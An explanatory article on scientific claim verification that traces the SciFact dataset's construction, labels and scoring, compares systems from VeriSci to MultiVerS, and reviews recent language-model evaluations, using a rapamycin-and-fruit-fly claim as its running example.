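# Can language models tell true scientific claims from plausible false ones? SciFact and the tests that followed

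## What it means to verify a scientific claim

Scientific claim verification is a task in natural language processing. A system receives a claim (a single checkable statement of a scientific finding) and the abstract of a research paper, and decides whether the abstract supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced the task in *Fact or Fiction*, together with SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 claims, most of them biomedical. They were responding to a scientific literature that had grown too fast for researchers, let alone the public, to keep up with. Researchers now also use the task to study whether language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it, can distinguish true findings from equally plausible false ones.

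One of the SciFact claims is "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies." Rapamycin is a drug that blocks TOR, a protein that helps cells respond to nutrients. The evidence comes from the abstract of *Mechanisms of Life Span Extension by Rapamycin in the Fruit Fly* (Bjedov, Toivonen and colleagues, 2010), which reports that "feeding rapamycin to adult Drosophila produces the life span extension" that biologists had seen in some mutant flies. The opposite claim, "Rapamycin speeds up aging in fruit flies," has the same grammar and nearly the same words. Someone who had never heard of the drug could not tell from the wording which of the two a biologist had written.

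A claim's label is the verdict on it given a particular abstract. Given the abstract by Bjedov and colleagues, the original claim gets the label "supported" and its twin gets "refuted". A claim that rapamycin improves memory in fruit flies would get "not enough information", because the abstract doesn't mention memory. Both people and models tend to confuse a claim that the abstract doesn't mention with one that it contradicts. The model's instructions in *SciClaims* (2025), a system for checking biomedical claims, explicitly warn against this.

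A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" also needs a justification. SciFact calls a minimal set of sentences from the abstract that suffices for the verdict a rationale. Under its *Evidence annotation guide*, a set suffices if a person who saw only those sentences could reasonably conclude that the claim is true, or that it is false. Annotators remove any sentence from the set that isn't needed for that conclusion. In the rapamycin abstract, the sentence about feeding adult flies is enough on its own. A later sentence, which reports that the drug increased longevity through one branch of the TOR pathway, is arguably enough too, so an abstract can contain more than one rationale for the same claim.

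Even this easy case requires some outside knowledge, such as that Drosophila is a fruit fly. Wadden and colleagues list the rapamycin claim among those their own system got wrong because it lacked such background knowledge. Verifying the claim also requires treating a longer life as a sign of slower aging.

### Truth, support and plausibility

Three questions about the rapamycin claim are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether this abstract supports it, and whether it sounds likely. Because the answers often coincide, a test can measure one of them while its designers believe they are measuring another.

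In SciFact, "supported" describes how a claim relates to the text of a paper. SciFact's guide tells annotators to set aside scientific skepticism and trust a paper's authors, even where the method looks flawed. A claim can therefore be labeled "supported" even if the experiment was bad and the claim is false.

Whether a claim is true depends on all the relevant evidence, and studies of rapamycin disagree more than a single abstract would suggest. *Effects of Target of Rapamycin and Phosphatidylinositol 3-Kinase Inhibitors* (Bearden, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the drug cut the life span of male flies from a comparatively long-lived strain by 26 to 45 percent at 100 to 400 micromolar, and made no difference at much lower doses. Bjedov and colleagues had found that flies lived longer at 200 and 400 micromolar. Differences in sex, strain, food and housing may all contribute to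 the discrepancy.

If the abstract by Bearden and colleagues replaces the earlier one, the labels swap. The altered claim is now supported, since annotators count evidence for a special case of a claim (here, high doses) as full support, and most annotators would probably mark the original as refuted. A label therefore depends on both the claim and the abstract. Wadden and colleagues also found conflicting evidence for a single claim when they ran their system on claims about COVID-19. For the claim that patients with coronavirus respond well to the drug pair lopinavir and ritonavir, the system found one abstract that reported a fall in viral load and another that reported that the treatment failed.

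Earlier fact-checking datasets gave each claim one global verdict, which is reasonable for the statement that Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States, with Wikipedia as the source. The SciFact paper argues that a global verdict on a scientific claim requires a systematic review by a team of experts, so its dataset does not label claims as true or false overall. A systematic review gathers all the studies that meet criteria fixed in advance, using methods written down before the work starts. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, the best-known producer of medical reviews, that a full review often takes more than two years after its protocol is published. For reviews of animal experiments, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* gives a median of 16.2 months from start to publication.

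The rapamycin claim shows what the extra work can reveal. Garratt, Nakagawa and Simons (2016), in *Comparative idiosyncrasies in life extension by reduced mTOR signalling*, pooled 48 published studies with data on more than 30,000 yeast cells, worms, flies and mice. Reducing the activity of the TOR pathway, by drug or mutation, lengthened median life in all four. The researchers also distinguished two ways of living longer: the risk of death can be lower throughout life, or it can rise more slowly with age. Demographers count only the slower rise as slower aging, and in flies the gain came mainly from the lower overall risk. A careful reviewer might therefore accept that rapamycin can lengthen a fly's life but object to the words "slows aging", even though the SciFact pair is correctly labeled "supported".

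The argument that reviewing a whole literature takes too much work is weaker now than it was in 2020. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) describes an AI system, otto-SR, that reproduced and updated an issue of Cochrane reviews in two days, the equivalent of about 12 years of human work. According to a paper covered in Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026), human oversight is still needed. Some researchers have begun to ask models directly whether the literature as a whole supports a claim. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), a claim counts as refuted if a thorough search finds nothing to support it. In SciFact, a lack of evidence in a single abstract means "not enough information". Scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable, even where the labels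 share a name.

Surface plausibility is how likely a statement sounds from its wording and from general patterns, regardless of the evidence supplied with it. A model also has stored knowledge (called parametric knowledge in the technical literature), which it retains from training and can use without reading the evidence. A model trained on many papers about rapamycin and long-lived flies may well assign a higher probability to "slows" than to "speeds up" before it is given any abstract. Researchers can measure such expectations with perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. Perplexity does not measure truth, so a false sentence in familiar phrasing can easily have a lower perplexity than a true but unexpected one.

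A prompt can specify which question a model should answer, but the model may answer a different one. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) uses one prompt that directs the model to verify a claim "strictly against the provided evidence" and another that directs it to verify the claim "using general knowledge". *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) tested whether ten models could confirm beliefs that a speaker had just stated. The truth of the belief is irrelevant to this task, but the models often checked the facts anyway. When the instructions forbade fact-checking, average accuracy on false beliefs rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent for plain verbs such as "believe", which suggests that many of the earlier errors came from doing the wrong task and not from a lack of ability.

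### Where plausibility and evidence disagree

Suppose one model reads the abstract correctly, and another ignores it and judges the claim by how likely it sounds. There are four ways to pair a rapamycin claim, either "slows aging" (plausible) or "speeds up aging" (implausible), with one of the two fly abstracts.

| | Abstract supports the claim | Abstract refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claim: "slows aging" | Abstract by Bjedov and colleagues. Reader: supported. Guesser: supported. | Abstract by Bearden and colleagues. Reader: refuted. Guesser: supported (wrong). |
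| Implausible claim: "speeds up aging" | Abstract by Bearden and colleagues. Reader: supported. Guesser: refuted (wrong). | Abstract by Bjedov and colleagues. Reader: refuted. Guesser: refuted. |

When plausibility and evidence agree, a model that reads the evidence correctly gives the same answers as one that guesses from plausibility, so only items where the two conflict can distinguish the models. If a tenth of a test's items are of this kind, the pure guesser scores 90 percent, and a model that reads half the abstracts correctly and guesses on the rest scores 95. The gap between them is five points on the whole test but fifty on the items where plausibility misleads. The quantity of interest is a model's evidence sensitivity, the degree to which its verdict changes when someone removes or reverses the evidence that decides the claim, and an overall score can hide this almost completely.

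Logic puzzles allow a clean measurement of the same kind. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested models on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, by asking whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Half the conclusions were true ("some dogs are canines") and half were false ("some dogs are cats"). One model, Qwen2.5-32B, was right 98 to 100 percent of the time when plausibility agreed with logic. When they disagreed, it was right on 61 percent of valid arguments with false conclusions and 67.5 percent of invalid arguments with true ones. Its overall accuracy of 82 percent obscures this difference. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the two low figures rose to 93 and 87 percent. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared humans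 with earlier models and found that both judged syllogisms more accurately when belief and logic agreed.

Models do not always lean toward the plausible. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions, each with randomized trials that answer it, and replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. Without the trials, models often chose "uncertain". When given the trials, nine models answered much as they had for the real treatment, even when the substitute was toxic. Even under a prompt that urged skepticism, no model's share of "uncertain" answers was, on average, as much as 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments. Mo and colleagues regard this as a possible danger to patients, but a model asked only whether the evidence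 supports a claim should answer this way. The results may differ from those on syllogisms because a trial report states its result outright, while a model has to work out a syllogism's conclusion itself.

Models also differ in how they respond to evidence that conflicts with their own verdicts. Sun, Shang and colleagues (*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, 2026) asked seven models for verdicts on general news and political claims without evidence, then supplied evidence that contradicted each verdict. They measured how often accurate evidence corrected a wrong verdict and how often a right verdict survived doctored evidence. Adding the two rates and subtracting 1 gives a margin, which is positive if good evidence corrects a model more often than bad evidence misleads it. The margin ranged from +0.235 for DeepSeek-v3 to −0.661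 for Llama3-8B. This scoring rewards a model for keeping a correct verdict when a doctored document contradicts it, whereas SciFact would mark the same answer wrong because it scores whether the verdict matches the document.

### False claims, distractors and scores

A test needs false claims, and papers rarely contain ready-made ones. Test-makers write counterfactual claims by altering true claims so that they become false but stay fluent and plausible. The simplest method is to reverse the direction of an effect, as in the rapamycin example.

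A distractor is a wrong option that the test-maker puts beside the right one, and its form varies between tests. It can be a counterfactual claim paired with the original, so that the model has to choose between two claims, or a whole abstract with altered results paired with the real one. In SciFact, it is an unaltered abstract on a similar topic that contains no evidence for the claim, and the difficulty is finding the right paper among similar ones. Judging plausibility may help a model choose between two claims without helping it choose between two genuine abstracts.

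When every item has one right answer, accuracy (the share of answers that are right) is enough. A system that must first search a collection for evidence can go wrong in two ways, by returning abstracts it should have left alone and by missing ones it should have found. Precision is the share of the answers given that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the system found. Say that ten abstracts in a collection bear on a set of claims. The system returns eight, and six of those are relevant and carry the correct label. Precision is 6/8, or 75 percent, and recall is 6/10, or 60 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

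F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't score well by doing well on only one. If a system returned all 100 abstracts in a collection and correctly labeled the ten relevant ones, its recall would be 100 percent and its precision 10 percent. The ordinary average of those is 55 percent, but F1 is 18 percent. A relevant abstract with the wrong label lowers both precision and recall, because it counts as a wrong answer and as a missed right one.

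Scores also depend on how much preparation a model has had. In zero-shot use, the model gets only instructions, with no training or worked examples for the task. In a typical prompt, from *DeepSciVerify* (2026), the model is given a passage, the paper's abstract and a claim, and must return one of three verdicts with a reason. Wadden and colleagues (2020) used "zero-shot" more loosely, for a system trained on claims about Wikipedia articles but on none from SciFact.

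Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the task. It usually raises scores, but the model may also learn how a particular dataset's false claims tend to sound. Researchers can check for this with a claim-only test, in which they train or ask a model to label claims without any abstracts and measure how often it guesses correctly. A zero-shot model isn't fine-tuned on the dataset, so it can't learn these patterns that way. It can still use knowledge stored from earlier training, which for a well-known paper may include the abstract in the test.

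## SciFact: expert-written claims and their negations

Scientists who cite a paper usually restate its finding in a sentence of their own. Wadden and colleagues built SciFact from these sentences because each contains an expert's assertion and cites the paper that should contain the evidence. The dataset pairs 1,409 claims with a collection of 5,183 abstracts.

The researchers started from S2ORC, an open collection of millions of scientific papers, and sampled articles from well-regarded journals ranging from basic biology (*Cell*, *Nature*) to clinical medicine (*JAMA*, *BMJ*). Every sampled article had at least ten citations and a free full text. The claim writers, four researchers with a background in scientific language processing and nineteen life sciences students, then received sentences from other papers that cited these articles.

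Each claim had to state a single finding about one aspect of one entity or process. Under SciFact's annotation guide, "Smoking causes lung cancer" is acceptable, but annotators should flag "Smoking causes lung cancer and discolored teeth" because its two assertions need separate evidence. One claim came from a citation sentence about the need for more research on a signaling pathway in fat tissue. The sentence also included a passing remark, with citations to two genetic studies, that the immune protein IL-6 plays a major role in "atherosclerotic CVD". The claim writer dropped the call for research and spelled out the abbreviation to get "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease."

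The writers did not see the cited abstracts. If they had, they would probably have borrowed the phrasing, and a system could have matched claims to evidence by shared words. This also meant that a cited abstract might not contain any evidence about the claim. Annotators found evidence in 63 percent of the cited abstracts. The rest became the dataset's "not enough information" cases, which are harder than random pairings because a scientist had thought the paper relevant enough to cite.

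### Negating true claims

Scientists rarely cite a paper for the opposite of what it found, so citation sentences yield almost no refuted claims. An expert in scientific language processing therefore wrote negations of some of the claims. Inserting "not" would have been the easiest way to do this, but a model could then learn to answer "refuted" whenever it met the word. The expert skipped any claim that needed such an obvious trigger. Most of the negations reverse the direction of an effect: "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became "A high microerythrocyte count raises vulnerability to severe anemia." (Microerythrocytes are unusually small red blood cells.)

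These precautions remove the most obvious verbal clues, and a model that saw only the claims reached just 44.5 percent accuracy. They can't remove differences in plausibility, because nearly every supported claim restates something a citing scientist believed, and nearly every refuted claim reverses such a statement. In terms of the rapamycin example, SciFact has many abstracts that support claims like "slows aging" or refute claims like "speeds up aging", but hardly any that refute the plausible claim.

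A system with enough biomedical knowledge could therefore often choose between "supported" and "refuted" without reading the abstract. To earn a high score, it would still have to find the right abstract and the right sentences. But it might do quite well by finding relevant sentences by their topic and then judging the direction of the effect by plausibility.

### Labels, agreement and distractors

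Annotators saw each claim beside one of its cited abstracts, chose a label and marked every rationale they could find. They had to pass a ten-question quiz before starting, and an expert reviewed their work until it was reliable.

| | Supported | Not enough information | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 332 | 304 | 173 | 809 |
| Development | 124 | 112 | 64 | 300 |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
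| Total | 556 | 516 | 337 | 1,409 |

Developers train a system on the first group of claims and adjust its settings on the second. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which hosts the dataset, keeps the test labels private. According to AI2's *SciFact* code repository, anyone who wants a test score must submit predictions to a public leaderboard.

To check the labels, Wadden and colleagues had a second annotator independently label 232 of the claim-abstract pairs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would produce by chance:

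κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 0.75 for SciFact's labels and 0.71 for the choice of evidence sentences. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and a kappa of 0.75 would mean the annotators chose the same label for about 83 percent of pairs.

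Agreement was this high partly because the researchers removed partially supported claims from the task. They did so after a pilot with the extra labels "partially supports" and "partially refutes" reached a kappa of only 0.48, mostly because annotators disagreed about what counted as partial. One partially supported claim said that treating the gut microbiome with antibiotics lowers free fatty acids in patients on high-fat diets, while the abstract reported this effect in mice. Evidence that is relevant but narrower or broader than the claim is common in medicine, and SciFact underrepresents it.

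For each citation sentence, the researchers also added five distractor abstracts to the collection, taken from papers that the same article cited in a different paragraph. These papers tend to cover related subjects, so a search by shared words will often return them. The citing scientists knew the papers but had not cited them for this finding, so the papers are unlikely to contain evidence the annotators never saw. If the researchers had used all the biomedical papers in S2ORC, many abstracts with relevant evidence would have had no label, and a system that found one would have lost points for a correct answer.

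### How SciFact scores a prediction

In the full task, a system receives only the claim. It has to search the 5,183 abstracts, return the ones that support or refute the claim, label each and select evidence sentences. Suppose one abstract in the collection is relevant to a claim and refutes it. The abstract has ten sentences, and annotators marked two rationales: sentences 4 and 7 together, and sentence 10 alone. A system returns this abstract with the label "refuted" and selects sentences 4, 9 and 10.

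Abstract-level scoring proceeds in three steps:

1. The abstract has to be one in which annotators found evidence for this claim. It is.
2. The label has to match theirs. Both are "refuted".
3. The selected sentences, of which there may be at most three, have to include at least one complete rationale. Sentence 10 is a complete rationale, so the abstract counts as correct.

The unnecessary sentence 9 doesn't lower the score here, but it does in sentence-level scoring, which gives credit for each correct sentence and penalizes the rest. Sentence 10 gets credit, but sentence 4 doesn't, because its rationale consists of sentences 4 and 7 and the system didn't select sentence 7. One of the three selected sentences is therefore correct, and the system has found one of the three sentences that annotators marked, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3.

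If the system had selected only sentences 4 and 9, the prediction would have failed the third step. It would still have counted under a looser version of the abstract-level score, which checks only the label. If the system had chosen the label "supported", the prediction would have received no credit under any of these scores.

Returning too many abstracts also lowers a system's score. A third of the test claims have no evidence in the collection, so a system should return nothing for them. This does not raise F1, since there was no evidence to find, but every abstract returned for such a claim lowers precision. A system therefore needs to recognize when an abstract on the right topic does not settle the claim.

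### VeriSci, the first baseline

Wadden and colleagues built a baseline system called VeriSci, which works in three stages. It first ranks abstracts by the words they share with the claim, giving more weight to rare words, and keeps the top three. A language model called RoBERTa-large then compares each sentence of those abstracts separately with the claim and selects likely evidence. Finally, a second copy of RoBERTa-large takes the claim together with the selected sentences and assigns a label. If the second stage selects no sentences, the label is "not enough information".

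On the test set, VeriSci reached an abstract-level F1 of 46.5, counting both label and evidence. When the researchers gave it the abstracts that contained evidence, F1 rose to 72.7. Most of the gain came from precision, which rose from 46.6 to 84.9 percent, while recall rose from 46.4 to 63.5 percent. So in the full task, VeriSci was wrong in some way about more than half of the abstracts it returned, and many of these errors must have been verdicts on abstracts that didn't settle the claim.

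The researchers also substituted perfect answers for one or two of VeriSci's three stages. Sentence-level F1 was around 80 with two perfect stages, around 60 with one, and 39.5 with none. Each of VeriSci's own stages therefore lowered F1 by about 20 points, so improving only the search or only the labeling would have left large losses elsewhere. Even with the right abstracts and evidence sentences, VeriSci's labeling stage reached an abstract-level F1 of only 83.3.

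Training data from outside science helped, but was not enough by itself. FEVER is a much larger fact-checking dataset whose writers made claims from Wikipedia sentences. A version of VeriSci trained only on FEVER scored 36.4 on the full task. A separate comparison on the development set tested labelers that were given the evidence sentences. The one trained on FEVER was right 67.6 percent of the time, the one trained on SciFact 75.7 percent, and the one trained on both 81.9 percent. Much of what a model learns from Wikipedia about support and contradiction evidently carries over to biomedicine. These comparisons are approximate because the test set is small. When the researchers repeatedly resampled its 300 claims, VeriSci's F1 had a standard deviation of about 3 points.

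### Five kinds of error

Wadden and colleagues sorted VeriSci's mistakes by the kind of reasoning that would have prevented them, and found five kinds.

Some claims, including the rapamycin claim, require background knowledge to verify. Another such claim is about antidepressants in experimental animals, and its evidence describes an effect of citalopram. Verifying it requires knowing that citalopram is an antidepressant and that "CSF" stands for cerebral spinal fluid.

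The system has to track the direction of an effect, meaning whether a quantity goes up or down. One SciFact claim is that CX3CR1, a receptor on certain immune cells, impairs the survival of T cells. The abstract reports that signaling through the receptor promoted their survival, which refutes the claim. *Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI* (Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives this as an example that its own, later system got right. Most of SciFact's negations reverse an effect, so a system that judges direction poorly will do especially badly on refuted claims.

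Some claims require a system to compare numbers. A claim from the COVID-19 trial put the chance that an infected person passes the virus to a household member or close contact at 10.5 percent. An abstract estimated it at 13.8 percent for close relatives, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.1 to 17.0, and at 19.3 percent for people at the same address. A system has to notice that 10.5 is below both estimates and below the confidence interval. Under the annotation guide, annotators were to follow what the claim's writer evidently meant, even where strict logic would give a different answer. Evidence that 150,000 Americans have asthma therefore contradicts the claim that 20,000 do, although a country with 150,000 patients also has 20,000.

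Biologists often learn what a gene does by disabling it. In an example from SciFact's guide, an abstract reports that stem cells of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, die when researchers suppress a gene called A20. This supports the claim that A20 promotes the cancer's growth, even though the claim is about what the gene does and the evidence is about what happens when it is suppressed. A system that matches "die" against "growth" will wrongly label the evidence a contradiction. Under the guide, annotators can make simple inferences of this kind but should reject evidence that needs an elaborate argument.

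A sentence can state a finding without repeating what the finding is about. One SciFact claim is that errors in giving drugs into a peripheral vein are most common with bolus doses, which staff inject all at once. The evidence sentence reads "Most errors occurred when giving bolus doses", and the abstract identifies the drugs as intravenous only in an earlier sentence. VeriSci's labeling stage received that earlier sentence only if the previous stage had selected it. In the COVID-19 trial, the system also returned an abstract about MERS, a different coronavirus disease, as evidence on a claim about treating COVID-19.

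### Larger models and the whole abstract

Pradeep and colleagues soon outperformed VeriSci with VerT5erini, which kept the same three stages but used T5, a much larger language model, for all of them. It reached an abstract-level F1 of 62.7 on the test set. In their tests on the development set, with the evidence sentences given, RoBERTa-large identified 81 percent of the supported claims but only 66 percent of the refuted ones. T5 identified 88 and 83 percent, which narrowed the gap from 15 points to 5. Refuted claims may be harder because of the reasoning they require, or because the training set contains only about half as many of them as supported claims, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

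*Overview and Insights from the SCIVER Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification* (Wadden and Lo, 2021) describes a competition on SciFact that AI2 and the University of Washington ran in 2021. Eleven teams took part. A version of VerT5erini that was also trained on the development claims had the best sentence-level F1, 63.4, compared with 39.5 for VeriSci. ParagraphJoint had the best abstract-level F1, 67.2, although its language model was about a tenth the size of T5. Its developers trained it on twelve abstracts without evidence for every one with evidence, and Wadden and Lo think this is probably why its precision was higher than VerT5erini's. They concluded that it might be time for harder tasks, such as searching a much larger collection or weighing several papers against each other.

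Most of these systems still chose a label from a few extracted sentences. MultiVerS (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) instead reads the claim, the title and the whole abstract together, using Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. It predicts the label from all of this, so the label doesn't depend on which sentences an earlier stage extracted. It also estimates how likely each sentence is to be evidence. If the label is "not enough information", the system returns no sentences. Otherwise it returns every sentence with an estimated probability above one half, or the most likely sentence if none is that high.

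The design also made training data easier to find, because MultiVerS can learn from abstracts whose evidence sentences nobody has marked. Many papers have titles that read like claims, such as "Vitamin B6 supplementation increases immune responses in critically ill patients", and the researchers treated the abstract of such a paper as support for its title. On the SciFact test set, MultiVerS reached an F1 of 72.5 for finding and labeling abstracts, without checking the evidence sentences, compared with 47.4 for VeriSci. With evidence sentences counted, MultiVerS scored 71.1. The best entry on AI2's SciFact leaderboard by early 2025 was less than a point higher.

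One experiment in the MultiVerS paper tests directly whether a correct label reflects the evidence that the model read. An annotator went through 128 SciFact claims with their abstracts. In 82 cases the marked evidence sentences were enough on their own, and in 46 they made sense only with the rest of the abstract, as with the sentence about bolus doses. The researchers compared three versions of their system:

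| | F1 where the sentences suffice | F1 where they need context |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole abstract | 84.5 | 72.7 |
| Trained and tested on extracted sentences | 90.7 | 70.0 |
| Trained on whole abstracts, tested on extracted sentences | 68.7 | 23.1 |

On the 46 context-dependent cases, the version in the bottom row often answered, correctly, that the sentences were insufficient, so its low recall of 13.0 percent on these cases is not a failure. The version in the middle row received the same kind of input but gave many more verdicts, and its recall was 60.9 percent. Wadden and colleagues conclude that it had learned to give verdicts on insufficient evidence. Its training examples had paired incomplete sentences with definite labels, so it learned to supply the missing context, perhaps by assuming that the sentence was about the same subject as the claim. That assumption is usually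 correct on SciFact, so making it raises the score.

### How close to human agreement

To estimate the best score a system could achieve, the MultiVerS team had two annotators independently label 151 claim-abstract pairs. The team treated one annotator's answers as correct and scored the other's as if a system had produced them. All the systems in the comparison were given the abstracts, so none had to search for them.

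| | Abstract-level F1 | Sentence-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 89.1 | 67.4 |
| VerT5erini | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| MultiVerS | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| ParagraphJoint | 74.1 | 64.1 |

The two best systems matched the reference sentences more closely than a second person did, but this doesn't mean they understood the abstracts better. People who agree that an abstract refutes a claim often choose different sentences as the best evidence, and a model trained on hundreds of examples can learn the habits of a particular group of annotators. The person still scored more than 7 points higher than either system on the labels.

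From these results, Wadden and colleagues concluded that one part of the task, deciding whether an abstract that contains evidence supports or refutes a claim, "may be nearly 'solved'" under two conditions. The claims must be atomic (each stating a single finding), and about 1,000 labeled claims from the same field must be available for training. Even under these conditions, "nearly" is a little too strong. The second annotator fell 11 points short of a perfect abstract-level score, and MultiVerS fell 19 points short.

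The requirement that claims be atomic excludes most scientific statements as people write them. A trained writer had to cut down the sentence about IL-6 to make it a claim, and a newspaper article or a patient's question would need the same treatment. HealthVer, a dataset of COVID-19 claims from web articles, contains claims with several parts. When the researchers trained MultiVerS on only 45 HealthVer claims instead of the full training set, its F1 fell by 23 points. With the same reduction in training data on SciFact, it fell by 9 points. The researchers suggest that the complexity of HealthVer's claims may explain the difference.

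The condition on training data excludes any field where nobody has paid experts to label claims. With no training examples from SciFact, MultiVerS scored 46.7 on it, about the same as VeriSci with full training. With 45 examples, MultiVerS scored 63.3, so a small amount of expert labeling recovers much of the lost performance.

The statement also leaves out the search for evidence, since it covers only abstracts that contain some. The MultiVerS paper shows that this omission can be misleading. The team trained the final system with 20 evidence-free abstracts per claim. A version trained without them did slightly better when given the right abstracts, with an F1 of 83.7 against 79.9. When both versions had to work from search results, the final system scored 72.5 and the other fell to 52.5, with a precision of only 38.9 percent, because it kept finding support or contradiction in abstracts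 that contained neither. Wadden and colleagues warn that scores obtained with the right abstracts supplied may not predict accuracy in real use, where a system might have to search hundreds of thousands of documents.

### Limits of the design

SciFact's claims and evidence limit what any score on it can show. The claims come from biomedicine, where many findings have the form "X raises Y" and are easy to reverse. A claim in geology or mathematics may have no such natural opposite. The evidence comes only from abstracts, so the label "not enough information" can apply to a claim that a table in the full paper settles. Abstracts also tend to state the main result plainly, whereas a reader of the full text may have to work it out from the data.

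The choice of well-cited papers matters more for today's models than it did for VeriSci. If a paper has at least ten citations, other scientists have repeated its finding in sentences much like the ones the claims came from. A model trained on much of the scientific literature has probably seen many of these findings several times, and could label the claims from stored knowledge.

SciFact contains no claim that one abstract supports and another refutes, although Wadden and colleagues found such claims as soon as they tried their system on COVID-19. A system can therefore give a claim the same verdict for every relevant abstract without lowering its score, so the dataset doesn't test whether the system would change its verdict when the evidence changes.

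## Language models as verifiers, on SciFact and beyond it

The systems that led SciFact's leaderboard learned the task from its training claims. Today, someone checking a claim is more likely to give a general language model the claim, the abstract and an instruction. Published scores for such models range from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests.

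### Three small models on the same evidence

Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that run on a laptop: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 448 claims from SciFact and 1,587 from CliniFact, a dataset of claims about clinical trials. For each claim, search software picked the five best-matching sentences from the source text and gave the same five to every model. The models had no training on either dataset and were prompted to use only those sentences.

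The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. It gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Qwen3 scored 79.4, Llama 72.0 and Mistral 63.9.

Most of the difference comes from the refuted claims. Qwen3 identified 80 percent of them, Llama 39 percent and Mistral 27 percent. Mistral labeled 57 of the 152 refuted claims "supported", while Qwen3 mislabeled two that way. Mistral probably matched the claim to the sentences by topic but missed the direction of the effect, as VeriSci often did. Guessing from plausibility would not produce these errors, because most refuted claims in SciFact reverse an accepted finding, and a guesser with some biomedical knowledge would reject them.

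The models look weaker on the SciFact claims alone, where their accuracy was between 70 and 78 percent. The researchers had dropped every SciFact claim without evidence, so answering "supported" every time would have been right for 66 percent of the rest. Many of the errors were answers of "not enough information". Across both datasets, Qwen3 gave that answer for a third of the supported claims. Some of those answers may have been justified, because for about 6 percent of the claims used to tune the search, the five sentences included none that annotators had marked as evidence.

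As a safeguard, the researchers also tried accepting a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if a second, smaller model agreed, and otherwise recording "not enough information". The second model was a version of DeBERTa trained on general text to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The rule corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones.

This experiment ranks the three models fairly, but it can't show which label is hardest. All the refuted claims came from SciFact and all the "not enough information" claims came from CliniFact, so each of these labels has its own subject matter and style.

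### Claims that arrive without evidence

Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, compared the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-5 with small models he fine-tuned on 1,008 SciFact examples. On SciFact's development set, GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 85.6 and GPT-5 reached 77.9, both zero-shot. The best fine-tuned model, a version of Mistral-7B, reached 88.4.

That lead depends on how Kumar prepared the data. He gave the models only the sentences that SciFact's annotators had marked as evidence. A claim labeled "not enough information" has no marked sentences, so its evidence field was empty. All the fine-tuned models learned to recognize the empty field and scored 100 on this label. On the other two labels, "supported" and "refuted", GPT-4o leads with an average F1 score of 87.3, compared with 82.6 for the fine-tuned Mistral and 82.1 for GPT-5.

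The empty fields come from using the marked sentences alone, though Kumar describes them as an artifact of SciFact. In the dataset, each of these claims still has an abstract that a scientist cited for it. A system given the abstract has to read it to find that it doesn't settle the claim.

Given the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" and an empty evidence field, GPT-4o answered "refuted". Statins do lower cholesterol, but GPT-4o must have drawn on stored knowledge to say so, and the correct answer for this task was "not enough information", which the fine-tuned Mistral gave. Kumar concludes that fine-tuning teaches a model to attend to the evidence. That is hard to accept, because Mistral could have got this answer right just by noticing that the field was empty.

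GPT-5 had the opposite problem. Its scores imply that nearly half of its "not enough information" verdicts were on claims that did have evidence, though it recognized 95.5 percent of the claims that came without evidence and had the best F1 of any model on refuted claims, 89.1. Kumar suspects that GPT-5's training made it too cautious. He ran it with minimal reasoning, so the result may understate its ability.

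### When the abstract is not enough

A cautious verdict is less harmful if it leads to a further search, and *DeepSciVerify* describes a system built on this idea. GPT-5.4 first reads the claim and the abstract of the cited paper. If its verdict is "supported" or "refuted", the system stops. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system looks for the full paper, divides it into long passages and selects up to two that are closest in meaning to the claim. GPT-4 then gives the final verdict.

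The developers chose these two models after comparing four models on 565 claims from SCitance, a small dataset derived from SciFact. GPT-5.4 was the most cautious and answered "not enough information" for 33 percent of the supported claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the other direction, calling 34 percent of the undecided claims "supported". The much older GPT-4 performed most evenly across the three labels, so it makes the final decision.

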